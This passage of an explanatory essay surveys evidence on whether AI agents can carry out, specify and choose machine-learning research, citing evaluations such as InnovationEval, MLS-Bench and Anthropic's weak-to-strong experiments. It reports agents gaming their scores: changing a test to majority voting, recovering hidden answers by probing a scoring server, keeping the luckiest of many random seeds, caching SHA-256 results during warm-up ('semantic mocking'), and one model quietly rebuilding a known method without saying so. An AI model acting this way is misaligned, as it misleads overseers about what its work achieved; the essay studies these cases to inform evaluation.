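In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues looked for significant reward hacking and found none. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The task may explain the difference. Epoch's agents had a score to raise, and repeated runs were an easy way to do it. An agent writing for a skeptical reviewer gains less from a slightly higher score. But with so few runs, the models or the wording of the instructions could also explain the difference.

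Epoch then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning that it was doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

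Supplying the idea did not solve the problem, so agents seem to lack more than good ideas. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, which counts against the claim that agents already do well at everything between specifying a task and checking its output. Fable 5.1's case is harder to classify. When a method known to work fails in your own experiment, the likely cause is an implementation mistake, and recognizing this takes judgment about evidence as well as coding skill.

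The comparison holds the agents to a high standard, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded and many human projects produce nothing comparable. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also score below 100%. InnovationEval has used only one target so far. Fable 5's score may also understate what Anthropic's models can do because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

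OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6 Sol is more favorable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, according to the company, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find suitable training configurations, select the chips and run the post-training script for Luna. This is compatible with Epoch's result because, by that description, Sol set up and ran a training procedure, whereas Epoch asked for a new one.

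### Solving the stages but not the pipeline

An AI agent can also fail at a whole project even when it can do each part. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. The work is from outside machine-learning research, though several of the tasks involve training models. The data came from experiments in which neuroscientists used light to control chosen nerve cells in fruit flies and filmed how the flies moved. Getting from the videos to a conclusion involves seven stages, some of which can take a specialist months.

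The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in two scaffolds, with three attempts at every stage. They then asked two of these agents, Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex, to build the whole pipeline. An attempt passed if it came close enough to the scientists' solution, or scored about as well as that solution on data labeled by people. The last column covers six attempts in which the agents had full instructions for every stage.

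| Stage | What the agent has to do | On its own | Within the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follow each fly through the video | 0 of 12 passed | 0 of 6 |
| Registration | Put all the tracks on one coordinate system | Usually passed | Passed less often |
| Keypoint tracking | Locate 21 points on each fly's body | Usually passed | 1 of 6 |
| Feature computation | Calculate measures of movement | Nearly always passed | 1 of 6, with correct tracks supplied |
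| Walking classification | Decide in which frames a fly is walking | Nearly always passed | 3 of 6 |
| Gait segmentation | Decide when each foot is on the ground | 2 of 12 passed | 0 of 6, with correct tracks supplied |
| Statistical comparison | Test whether controlling the cells changed the flies' steps | Opus passed; GPT-5.4 did so less often | 0 of 6 |

Some decline is expected, because an agent with a 90% chance of getting each of seven stages right has less than a 50% chance of getting all seven right. But that doesn't explain the drop in keypoint tracking or walking classification, because the researchers graded those stages separately, so errors earlier in the pipeline couldn't affect them. The agents did worse work when they had more to do. They trained models for less time and skipped steps they had taken when given a stage alone. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for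 those two stages broke the required format, a mistake they didn't make on single stages.

To locate the problem, the researchers replaced the agents' body tracking with correct data, but the final stage still failed every time. When they supplied correct inputs from all the earlier stages, Claude Code passed the final stage in two of three attempts and Codex in one of three. Much of the trouble therefore came from errors that accumulated over the earlier stages.

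In six further attempts, the agents received only the raw data and the scientific goal, and had to work out the stages themselves. Claude Code's average score on the final comparison was 0.47 out of a required 1.0, the same as with full instructions. Codex scored 0.23, compared with 0.30 with full instructions. Writing the stages down in advance did little to help these agents because they had trouble keeping track of the work.

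Within single stages, the most striking difference was between tasks that came with a measure of success and tasks that didn't. Keypoint tracking had labeled examples and a score. Whenever an agent made more than one attempt, the last was better than the first, and in 9 of 11 such trials the agent submitted its best version. Body tracking had no score, so the agents had to judge whether the tracks looked right. They submitted a version worse than their best in 6 of 8 trials, and worse than their first in 4.

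The agents tried to check their tracks by drawing them over the video frames and looking at the pictures, as a scientist would, but they often missed obvious errors or explained them away. In one submission, every correctly detected fly had a marker to one side of it. On four occasions, an agent also stopped a training run because it believed the run had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it had.

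Horstmann and colleagues studied one pipeline in depth, with three attempts per test, and tested older models than the shadow evaluations did. Comparing agents with the scientists' solutions also assumes that those solutions are right. While preparing the tasks, the researchers found bugs in the scientists' code that had survived peer review.

### Newer models

AI companies have released several generations of models since these tests began, and the evidence on the newer ones is patchier. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations on more papers, with models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Epoch has tried newer models on its own staff's work, which ranges from planning research projects to graphic design. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards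 Epoch applies to people. Hong (2026) later found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A score of 65% could mean that a person has only a third of the work left to do, or that the missing third makes the rest useless. For example, a research plan with a good literature review might score well on a checklist but still be useless because its experiment can't answer the question.

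Two results from November are closer to machine-learning research. A benchmark called FrontierML gives agents 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 research challenges, and lets them design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same update, METR found that the models were still improving exponentially on some other tasks.

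At least one weakness that seemed related to the failed projects has since shrunk. Kirgis and colleagues argued that agents don't learn from setbacks, citing a complex board game at which Opus 4.8 and other models failed to improve over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 now improve substantially within ten games. Players can see who is winning a board game, and research projects seldom give such clear feedback, so this doesn't show that the same models would know when to abandon a failing idea. But it makes the results from Opus 4.8 a less reliable guide to how these models would handle an open question over six days.

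## Why is it hard to state a research task precisely enough?

Researchers carefully framed each task in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval before an agent saw it. A request to a colleague is usually much shorter. Someone on the data-filter team might write only "Check whether dropping pages with more than 30% repeated lines improves our model." The request seems clear, but many different experiments would fit it, so the agent has to make at least five choices before training anything.

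| Choice | Some reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Model size | A tiny model that trains in an hour, or one close to the size the team plans to release |
| Baseline | The raw text, the text after the team's existing filters, or the raw text with as many pages removed at random |
| Compute budget | The same amount of training text for both models, or one pass through whatever text each has |
| Test sets | General knowledge, programming problems, or prediction of unseen text |
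| What counts as an improvement | Any higher average, a gain bigger than chance variation between runs, or a gain with no loss on any test |

The compute budget alone can determine whether the filter helps. Suppose the team has 10 billion tokens of text and the filter removes 2 billion. If the agent trains both models on 8 billion tokens, the model trained on filtered text scores higher, 42.0% to 41.2%, as before. If the agent trains each model once on all the text available to it, the filtered model still scores 42.0%, but the unfiltered model trains on 2 billion more tokens and might score 42.6%.

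Both readings are defensible. A team with more text than it can train on should want the first, because it can replace the discarded pages with better ones, while a team that is short of text should want the second. The agent can't tell from the brief which kind of team wrote it, and whichever reading it picks, the code will run properly and the answer will look clear.

### Why people leave things out

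People leave out many requirements because they haven't thought of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually write prompts. They start with a short one, look at the output, and add an instruction when something is wrong. This reveals only the requirements that the first few outputs happen to violate. It tends to miss requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as mentioning visas when a trip is abroad. Similarly, in the data-filter project, nobody will notice that the rule deletes choruses if none of the pages the team inspects contains a song.

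Sakana AI found a similar gap in its instructions while testing the successor to The AI Scientist. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the algorithm that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one scaffold, the agent also changed the test. The model was supposed to answer each problem once, but the agent let it answer several times and counted the most common answer, which raised the measured accuracy without improving the training. The researchers had not specified that the test must stay fixed, and the automatic checks covered only the criteria they had listed. The researchers found the change when they audited the programs afterwards.

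Other requirements go unwritten because they are obvious to everyone on the team. The team may know that an earlier step already removes duplicate pages, or that its model will mostly read legal forms, where repeated lines are normal. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long programming and office tasks, classifies this as missing context. Its example is an instruction to "send the report to the team", which doesn't specify which team or whether to use email or chat. In the study, agents without the context made systematically wrong assumptions.

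Sometimes the person asking doesn't yet have the information needed to make the question precise. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. They picked out those in which the researcher rewrote the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked, most often a limit on its scope, such as a period or a population. Because the sample includes only questions that people revised, it can't show how often a first attempt is good enough. But the researchers could probably supply some of the added details only after reading an answer.

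Results also change which questions are worth asking. If the filter improves general knowledge but harms programming, perhaps because code is full of repeated lines, the team may want a separate rule for code, which no one could have put in the original brief. Sakana's researchers revised their instructions in this way during a project on an unusual method for training neural networks. They began with image classification, then moved to learning by trial and reward and added a new constraint for that part. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that goals often change in ordinary workplaces too, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the task well.

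A complete brief can take nearly as much work to write as the project itself. For the filter, it would have to define a line, including whether menus and blank lines count, fix every training setting, and explain what to do after a crash. A brief that detailed would already describe most of the program in English. The Agentic Scientist needs this kind of specification before its agents can start: a working first program, another program that scores each attempt, and a machine-readable contract that defines what the agents may submit and how the software will evaluate it.

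Long briefs can also make the work worse. Yang and colleagues found that models' accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as the number of requirements in a prompt grew. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, although the agents in the shadow evaluations also drifted from their written rules. Following instructions too closely can also hurt results. In Sakana's mathematics experiments, Codex kept to the prompt more strictly than the other agents and never adjusted the training settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results.

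### What agents do with an incomplete brief

Wen, Dong and colleagues measured how missing information affects three deep research agents by removing details from almost 900 research questions and comparing the results. They graded every answer against the original question. Removing a limit on scope or replacing a technical term with a vague one usually lowered the scores significantly, while removing preferences about the answer mattered less. The accuracy of the citations did not change detectably. A reader could therefore receive a well-sourced answer to a different question, and checking the sources would not expose the problem.

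The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking the user. Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers without one in three of four conditions, possibly because agents noticed only the larger gaps. Two small models trained for deep research beat GPT-5.4 when the question was complete, but generally lost more quality than GPT-5.4 when it was incomplete.

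Pu and colleagues tested whether agents do better on incomplete tasks when they can ask questions. They removed one or two important details from tasks that require an agent to use several software tools, then let some agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows how often three models succeeded in at least one of three attempts. All three models had solved every task in its complete form.

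| Model | One detail missing | One missing, questions allowed | Two details missing | Two missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

The drops are larger than random omissions would cause, because Pu and colleagues deliberately filled half of the set with tasks that agents always failed without the missing detail. Letting the agents ask questions recovered much of the loss, but none of the three models got back to 100%. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, each of which would interrupt a real person, while the Gemini models asked too few.

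Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the reference could lead them to ask. Similarly, it might be better for the filter team to leave out test sets than to ask for "the usual benchmarks".

The simulated user always had the right answer, so these results are optimistic for research. If an agent asks the filter team whether text is scarce, someone can tell it, but the team may not have decided how large a gain would justify the filter.

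### Replacing the brief with a score

A fixed score avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers write a program that scores any attempt, which both defines success and checks whether an attempt achieved it. They write the program once, and the agent can reuse it indefinitely. Judging the 700 experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch by hand, at ten minutes each, would take a person about 117 hours.

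Autoresearch scores each model by how well it predicts text that it has not trained on. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* explains that this measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary, so models with different designs can be compared fairly. Each run has a fixed length, which also fixes the compute budget. The agent found its 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the improvements cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

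The five-minute limit also favours some changes over others. In one published log, the agent halved the amount of text the model processes before each update, which fits more updates into five minutes but might not help in a run of several weeks. adlrocha's *Auto-research* adds that the agent tunes the program for the particular chip it runs on, so its results don't carry over to other machines. Karpathy's own project, nanochat, has rules for improvements that go beyond speed and test scores. A change must be principled enough to work for models of different sizes, and its code must be readable and not too "hacky", which someone has to judge by reading it.

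Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs. A language model rewrites promising ones, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go back into the collection for further changes. The company reported that AlphaEvolve made one operation used in training its Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by about 1%. The gain carried over easily to training because the score closely matched the goal. Google wanted the same calculation done faster, and the evaluator could time it.

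Anthropic tried a problem where the score is further from the goal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{new method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

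If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers, and a new method reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each proposed ideas, trained models, sent the models' predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and shared its findings with the other copies. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

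Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents developed their methods on judgments about chat responses, and that these methods carried over unevenly to mathematics and programming. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming model worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so a better attempt might have worked.

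The experiment also suggests that a brief needs to state the goal exactly but works better when it leaves the method open. The agents had a precise goal, and they did best when each began from a different but vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. They did worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps or gave them specific ideas to carry out.

### What a score leaves out

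The agents also raised the PGR in ways that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct answers held on the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others trained with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a training run) and kept the luckiest result, much as the agents in InnovationEval had. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

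In some of these cases of reward hacking, the agents are best understood as following a faulty specification. The researchers wanted a method for learning from a weak supervisor, but they asked for a high PGR, and choosing the most common answer achieved that. Sakana's agents likewise exploited a gap in the rules when they changed the test. A faulty specification explains the stolen answers less well, because a human researcher would recognise that as cheating without a written rule. In that case, the agents also failed to respect an obvious intention.

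Adding rules did not solve the problem, because the agents found new tricks when Wen, Qiu and colleagues patched the environment. Limiting how often the agents could submit predictions worked only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning, with scoring designed to reward better methods and block the usual shortcuts. In each task, an agent may change only one component, such as the formula that a model learns to minimise. The agent receives at least three strong human-designed methods for comparison, and the evaluators test its method in at least three settings to see whether any improvement generalises. A limit on model size stops the agent from raising its score just by using a bigger model.

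For each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Lyu and colleagues combine the settings with a geometric mean, so that success in one can't make up for failure in another. A method that scores 90, 90 and 10 across three settings has an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43.

The best human methods averaged 42.6 across the 12 areas. They fall short of 50 because different methods win in different settings. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 came closest with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9 and GPT-5.4 with 27.8. Opus beat the human methods in some areas, including optimization, where it scored 50.1 to their 41.3. But each agent could test its ideas only three times, far fewer than a human researcher normally would.

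Without the size limit, agents sometimes scored higher by submitting larger models, and a few of those beat the best human method. In another test, Lyu and colleagues showed the agents only two of the three settings and gave them much more computing power to search for improvements. With two of the search methods, scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one. In the standard test, however, most models narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings as they revised their work, so optimizing a score doesn't always lead to overfitting.

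Scoring agents on several benchmarks at once can help considerably. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up to the weak-to-strong experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. For each behaviour, the agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks without harming its general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten behaviours, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

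This is good evidence that people can specify some research goals well enough for agents to pursue them alone. But Chen and colleagues had to choose and validate the benchmarks, keep one hidden, set limits on training and use other AI models to inspect the code for forbidden shortcuts. They could also draw on years of earlier work that had turned deception and the other behaviours into measurable tests. A comparable specification for the data filter might include several kinds of text, two model sizes and a hidden test set, but the team would still have to decide whether the models should see equal amounts of text.

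Benchmarks for research agents favour problems that someone has already specified precisely. *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, includes only machine-learning tasks with objective measures, because judging more subjective research needs experts and is hard to do at scale. High scores on such benchmarks are weaker evidence of how well an agent would handle a project that starts from a one-sentence description.

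### Can an AI system write the specification?

The Agentic Scientist tries to turn a short brief into a full specification automatically. One agent designs the experiment, and another reviews the design and fixes any problems. A third writes the starting program, the scoring programs and the contract. The software then runs tests, and an AI judge checks that the programs match the design and that the final test uses different data from the search.

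Lange and colleagues report that this works for simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space. For larger ones, such as improving a model that predicts how a game of Pong will unfold, they say it may fail to produce a program, a scorer and a contract that match what the rest of the system needs. They prepared all five tasks in their main evaluation by hand.

In one case study, once the system had a specification, it designed an optimization method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven robot-control tasks not used in the search. Lange and colleagues conclude that writing precise specifications and auditing results are becoming central research skills.

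Better software may fix some of the drafting failures, since they partly concern whether the pieces fit together. A gap in the original brief is harder to detect. A drafting agent given the filter team's one sentence could choose 8 billion tokens for each model and write a perfect scorer for that experiment. Every check would pass, because the checks compare the programs with the agent's own design, but the team would get the wrong answer if text is scarce.

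### Do stronger models need less explanation?

A common reply is that better models will work out what people mean, as an experienced colleague does. Some evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models reliably met 41.1% of them without being told to. The strongest model in the study, o3-mini, met 44.7%. Current models would probably meet more.

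Models met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format but only 22.9% of those that applied in special cases. Models can learn from their training what most people want, but this helps less with one team's unusual needs. After a model update, large drops in performance were also almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A team that relies on the agent to infer that it should keep lyrics might find that a later version deletes them.

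Short requests can be enough when success is easy to recognise, as it was when Anthropic's training jobs were crashing. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where benchmarks already defined the goal, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

In open-ended work, a model that is better at inference can fill in some kinds of missing information more easily than others. It should realise that it must not change the test, because almost every researcher would agree on that. It needs access to the team's documents or a chance to ask before it can learn that the team is short of text. If nobody has decided how much improvement would justify the filter, there is no intention to infer.

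An agent could get around part of this by trying several interpretations. For example, it could train the unfiltered model on both 8 billion and 10 billion tokens and report that the answer depends on whether text is scarce. Two options for each of the five choices would give 32 versions of the experiment. At two five-minute runs per version, they would take less than six hours on one chip. The same approach would be far too expensive for models that take weeks to train, so someone would have to choose which versions were worth running.

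## Can AI systems choose and refine the research question themselves?

Deciding which versions of the data-filter experiment are worth running takes research judgment, the ability to choose worthwhile questions, see when an approach has failed, and know when the evidence is sufficient. People usually acquire it in stages. Anthropic observes that its newer employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems deserve work. An agent's decisions fall into roughly the same three levels.

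| Level | Anthropic's example | The data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a stated task | Fix an export button | Train both models and report the scores |
| Choosing the next step | Find out why a network slows down under heavy load | After a gain of 0.8 points, decide whether to inspect the script, repeat the runs or try a larger model |
| Choosing the project | Decide what the team should build next quarter | Decide whether repeated lines are worth studying |

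### Carrying out a stated task

Agents are strongest at this level, but they rarely invent anything. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 long tasks, such as developing small models and speeding up software. Each task came with a goal, a working but deliberately mediocre program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and an automatic verifier that scored submissions from 0 to 1. Every model tried every task three times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.74, and the lowest was 0.50.

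The agents' code usually worked. Li and colleagues scored whether each new version ran and gave correct results, deducting for failed builds, and all seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97. A separate measure combined how soon the agents found a strong solution with how strong it was, and scores on it ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. The models differed more on this second measure, but the two measures use different formulas, so the lower scores don't prove that finding a good direction is harder than writing the code.

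To look for new ideas, the researchers took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories, and people then reviewed every solution it had labeled novel. Only three kept the label. In the largest group, 111 solutions, the agent had combined a standard approach with several known techniques. Another 16, about five times the number of novel solutions, exploited shortcuts in the evaluation.

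The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the highest-scoring models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Kimi, whose task was to predict the next frame of a video, estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the previous frame to match, and corrected the remaining error. Each part of this method was familiar, but combining them this way doesn't follow from the standard approaches to the task.

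The rate of three in 252 is hard to judge because Li and colleagues have no figure for how often human experts would invent something on the same tasks. Making a program faster seldom requires a new idea, and picking each model's highest-scoring attempt may favor dependable methods over original ones. The human reviewers also looked only at solutions that Opus had called novel, so they would have missed any novel ones that it had classified differently. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of optimization and say it may not extend to more open-ended science.

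### Choosing the next step

During those runs, the agents also had to decide what to try next. To test whether the agents learned from their earlier attempts, Li and colleagues branched runs near the halfway point. One copy of the agent continued as normal, while the other started from the same program without its memory, its notes or the comments in the code. For six of the seven models, the next version of the program was better on average when the agent kept its memory. The gain ranged from 0.04 points for Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0. In a smaller number of cases, memory made the result worse because the agent held on to a misleading early conclusion.

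Better software can help an AI system judge when to change course. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold for LongCat-2.0, and one addition prompted the agent, after every five saved versions, to consider whether progress had stalled and a bigger change was due. In response, the agent on one task stopped refining its Python code and rewrote it in C, a faster language, and its score then rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The new scaffold also helped on similar tasks but brought no clear gain on unrelated ones.

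Anthropic has compared models' choices with those of its own researchers. It examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic identified a moment when the researcher took a detour that temporarily took the work off track, for a total of 129 moments. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

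Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person could have made a better choice. Suppose someone on the data-filter team spent a day adjusting training settings before discovering that the script had missed most of the pages. Any model that suggested looking at the filtered text would win that comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like test of human and model judgment, and uses the human choice mainly as a baseline for comparing models over time.

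Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview scored 64% on detours and 20% on all other decisions, detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of decisions for it to beat the researchers overall. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are, but its researchers probably don't go astray that often.

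The 20% figure shows that the judge doesn't simply favor Claude. But the judge knew only how the researcher's choice had turned out. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, some of which might also have led to detours. Judging in hindsight can also be unfair to the researcher, since it is often sensible to test the most likely explanation first, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Even a much higher score would not show that Claude could direct research. In every session, a person had already chosen the problem, and Anthropic had already found the point at which a better decision was possible. An agent working alone has to notice such points, and the agents in the shadow evaluations often failed to abandon weak approaches. It also has to make many decisions in a row, each affecting the options for the next. Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of next-step decisions,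 which is a good reason to measure them.

### Choosing the project

The most direct evidence of who supplies the ideas at a leading AI company is OpenAI's interviews with its researchers, published in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

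That suggests a real change between two closely related models, though it's hard to say how large. "Helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed the central idea, or that it found a pattern in some results and a researcher worked out why it mattered. Having an insight about pretraining is also different from deciding to spend months on pretraining. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development". At Anthropic, too, the work Claude led began with a broad prompt from a person.

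A much larger experiment gave agents more freedom to choose their questions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a common server and reviewed each other's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

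The agents most often studied continual learning, which is how a model can learn new things without losing what it already knows. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers on the same subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Similarly, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and went no further. When people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

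This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for novelty. In a second comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies against similar human preprints, without being told who had written which. The human papers scored only 0.39 points out of 10 higher on novelty, and the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigor. But AI judges that read only the text did badly in the project's own tests, so the small gap is also weak evidence that the agents' studies are nearly as novel. The rules may also have affected what the agents chose to study. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, which encourages honesty but gives an agent less reason to keep looking for a solution.

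In controlled trials, the agents that could see each other's scores also converged on an early leader instead of exploring other directions. This makes a large group of agents much less useful than it would be if they pursued different ideas.

Producing candidate questions is much easier. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. This shows how scientists prefer to divide the work, which may differ from what the models could do.

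More ideas are useful only if someone can tell which are worth testing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Anthropic likewise says that its employees now have far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. These backlogs could reflect a lack of equipment or computing power as well as a lack of judgment, but judgment is more valuable when equipment and computing power are scarce. In a few minutes, an agent could suggest fifty ways to clean the filter team's text, but if the team can test only five on a large model, the difficult part is choosing which five.

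### Can research judgment be trained?

Anthropic thinks research judgment, or "taste", might be another skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. Models once struggled to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, but later learned to do both. Every capability that the company can measure, including success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same upward curve. Anthropic also argues that progress in AI needs less taste than people suppose. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

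Some of Li and colleagues' results support this optimism. They had each model write down lessons from a task it had finished, then attempt other tasks of the same type with and without those lessons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons were mainly about checking the constraints, verifying results and going back to an earlier version when a change failed. With these lessons and no retraining, its average score rose by 0.09, and the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

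The case against AI systems choosing and refining research questions starts with how models learn such skills. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens behavior that earns a high score. This works well when a program can score each attempt within minutes. In machine-learning research, however, useful evidence arrives only after the experiments have run, as *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) points out, and a disappointing result may come from a misread specification, a coding mistake, the data or the computing system. If a new data filter fails to help, for example, the team can't immediately tell whether the idea or the test was at fault.

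Feedback on the choice of project is also sparse. Karpathy's autoresearch got 700 scores in two days. A team that finishes one project every three months would need 175 years to collect 700 results, and it would never learn how the projects it rejected would have turned out. Experts disagree about which results are good, as the two NeurIPS committees did, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn partly from noise.

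Replacing those verdicts with a simple score creates a different problem, because a model can raise its score without improving its work. Gemini 3.1 Pro included a trick it called "semantic mocking" in its written lessons. On a later task, it had to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. It computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy when the timer was running. Its best score jumped by 0.62, although the function was no faster. Li and colleagues warn that stronger training on the same kind of score could teach models to look for shortcuts instead of doing better research. They call for tasks that also reward novelty, validity and generality, but someone would then have to judge those qualities.

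Much of the disagreement is about whether judgment learned on quick, measurable tasks carries over to slow, ambiguous ones. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, yet keep falling short outside it. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some of the necessary generalization. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that such a gap could persist. He said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but research is still held up wherever the model has worse judgment than people or can't check itself well enough.

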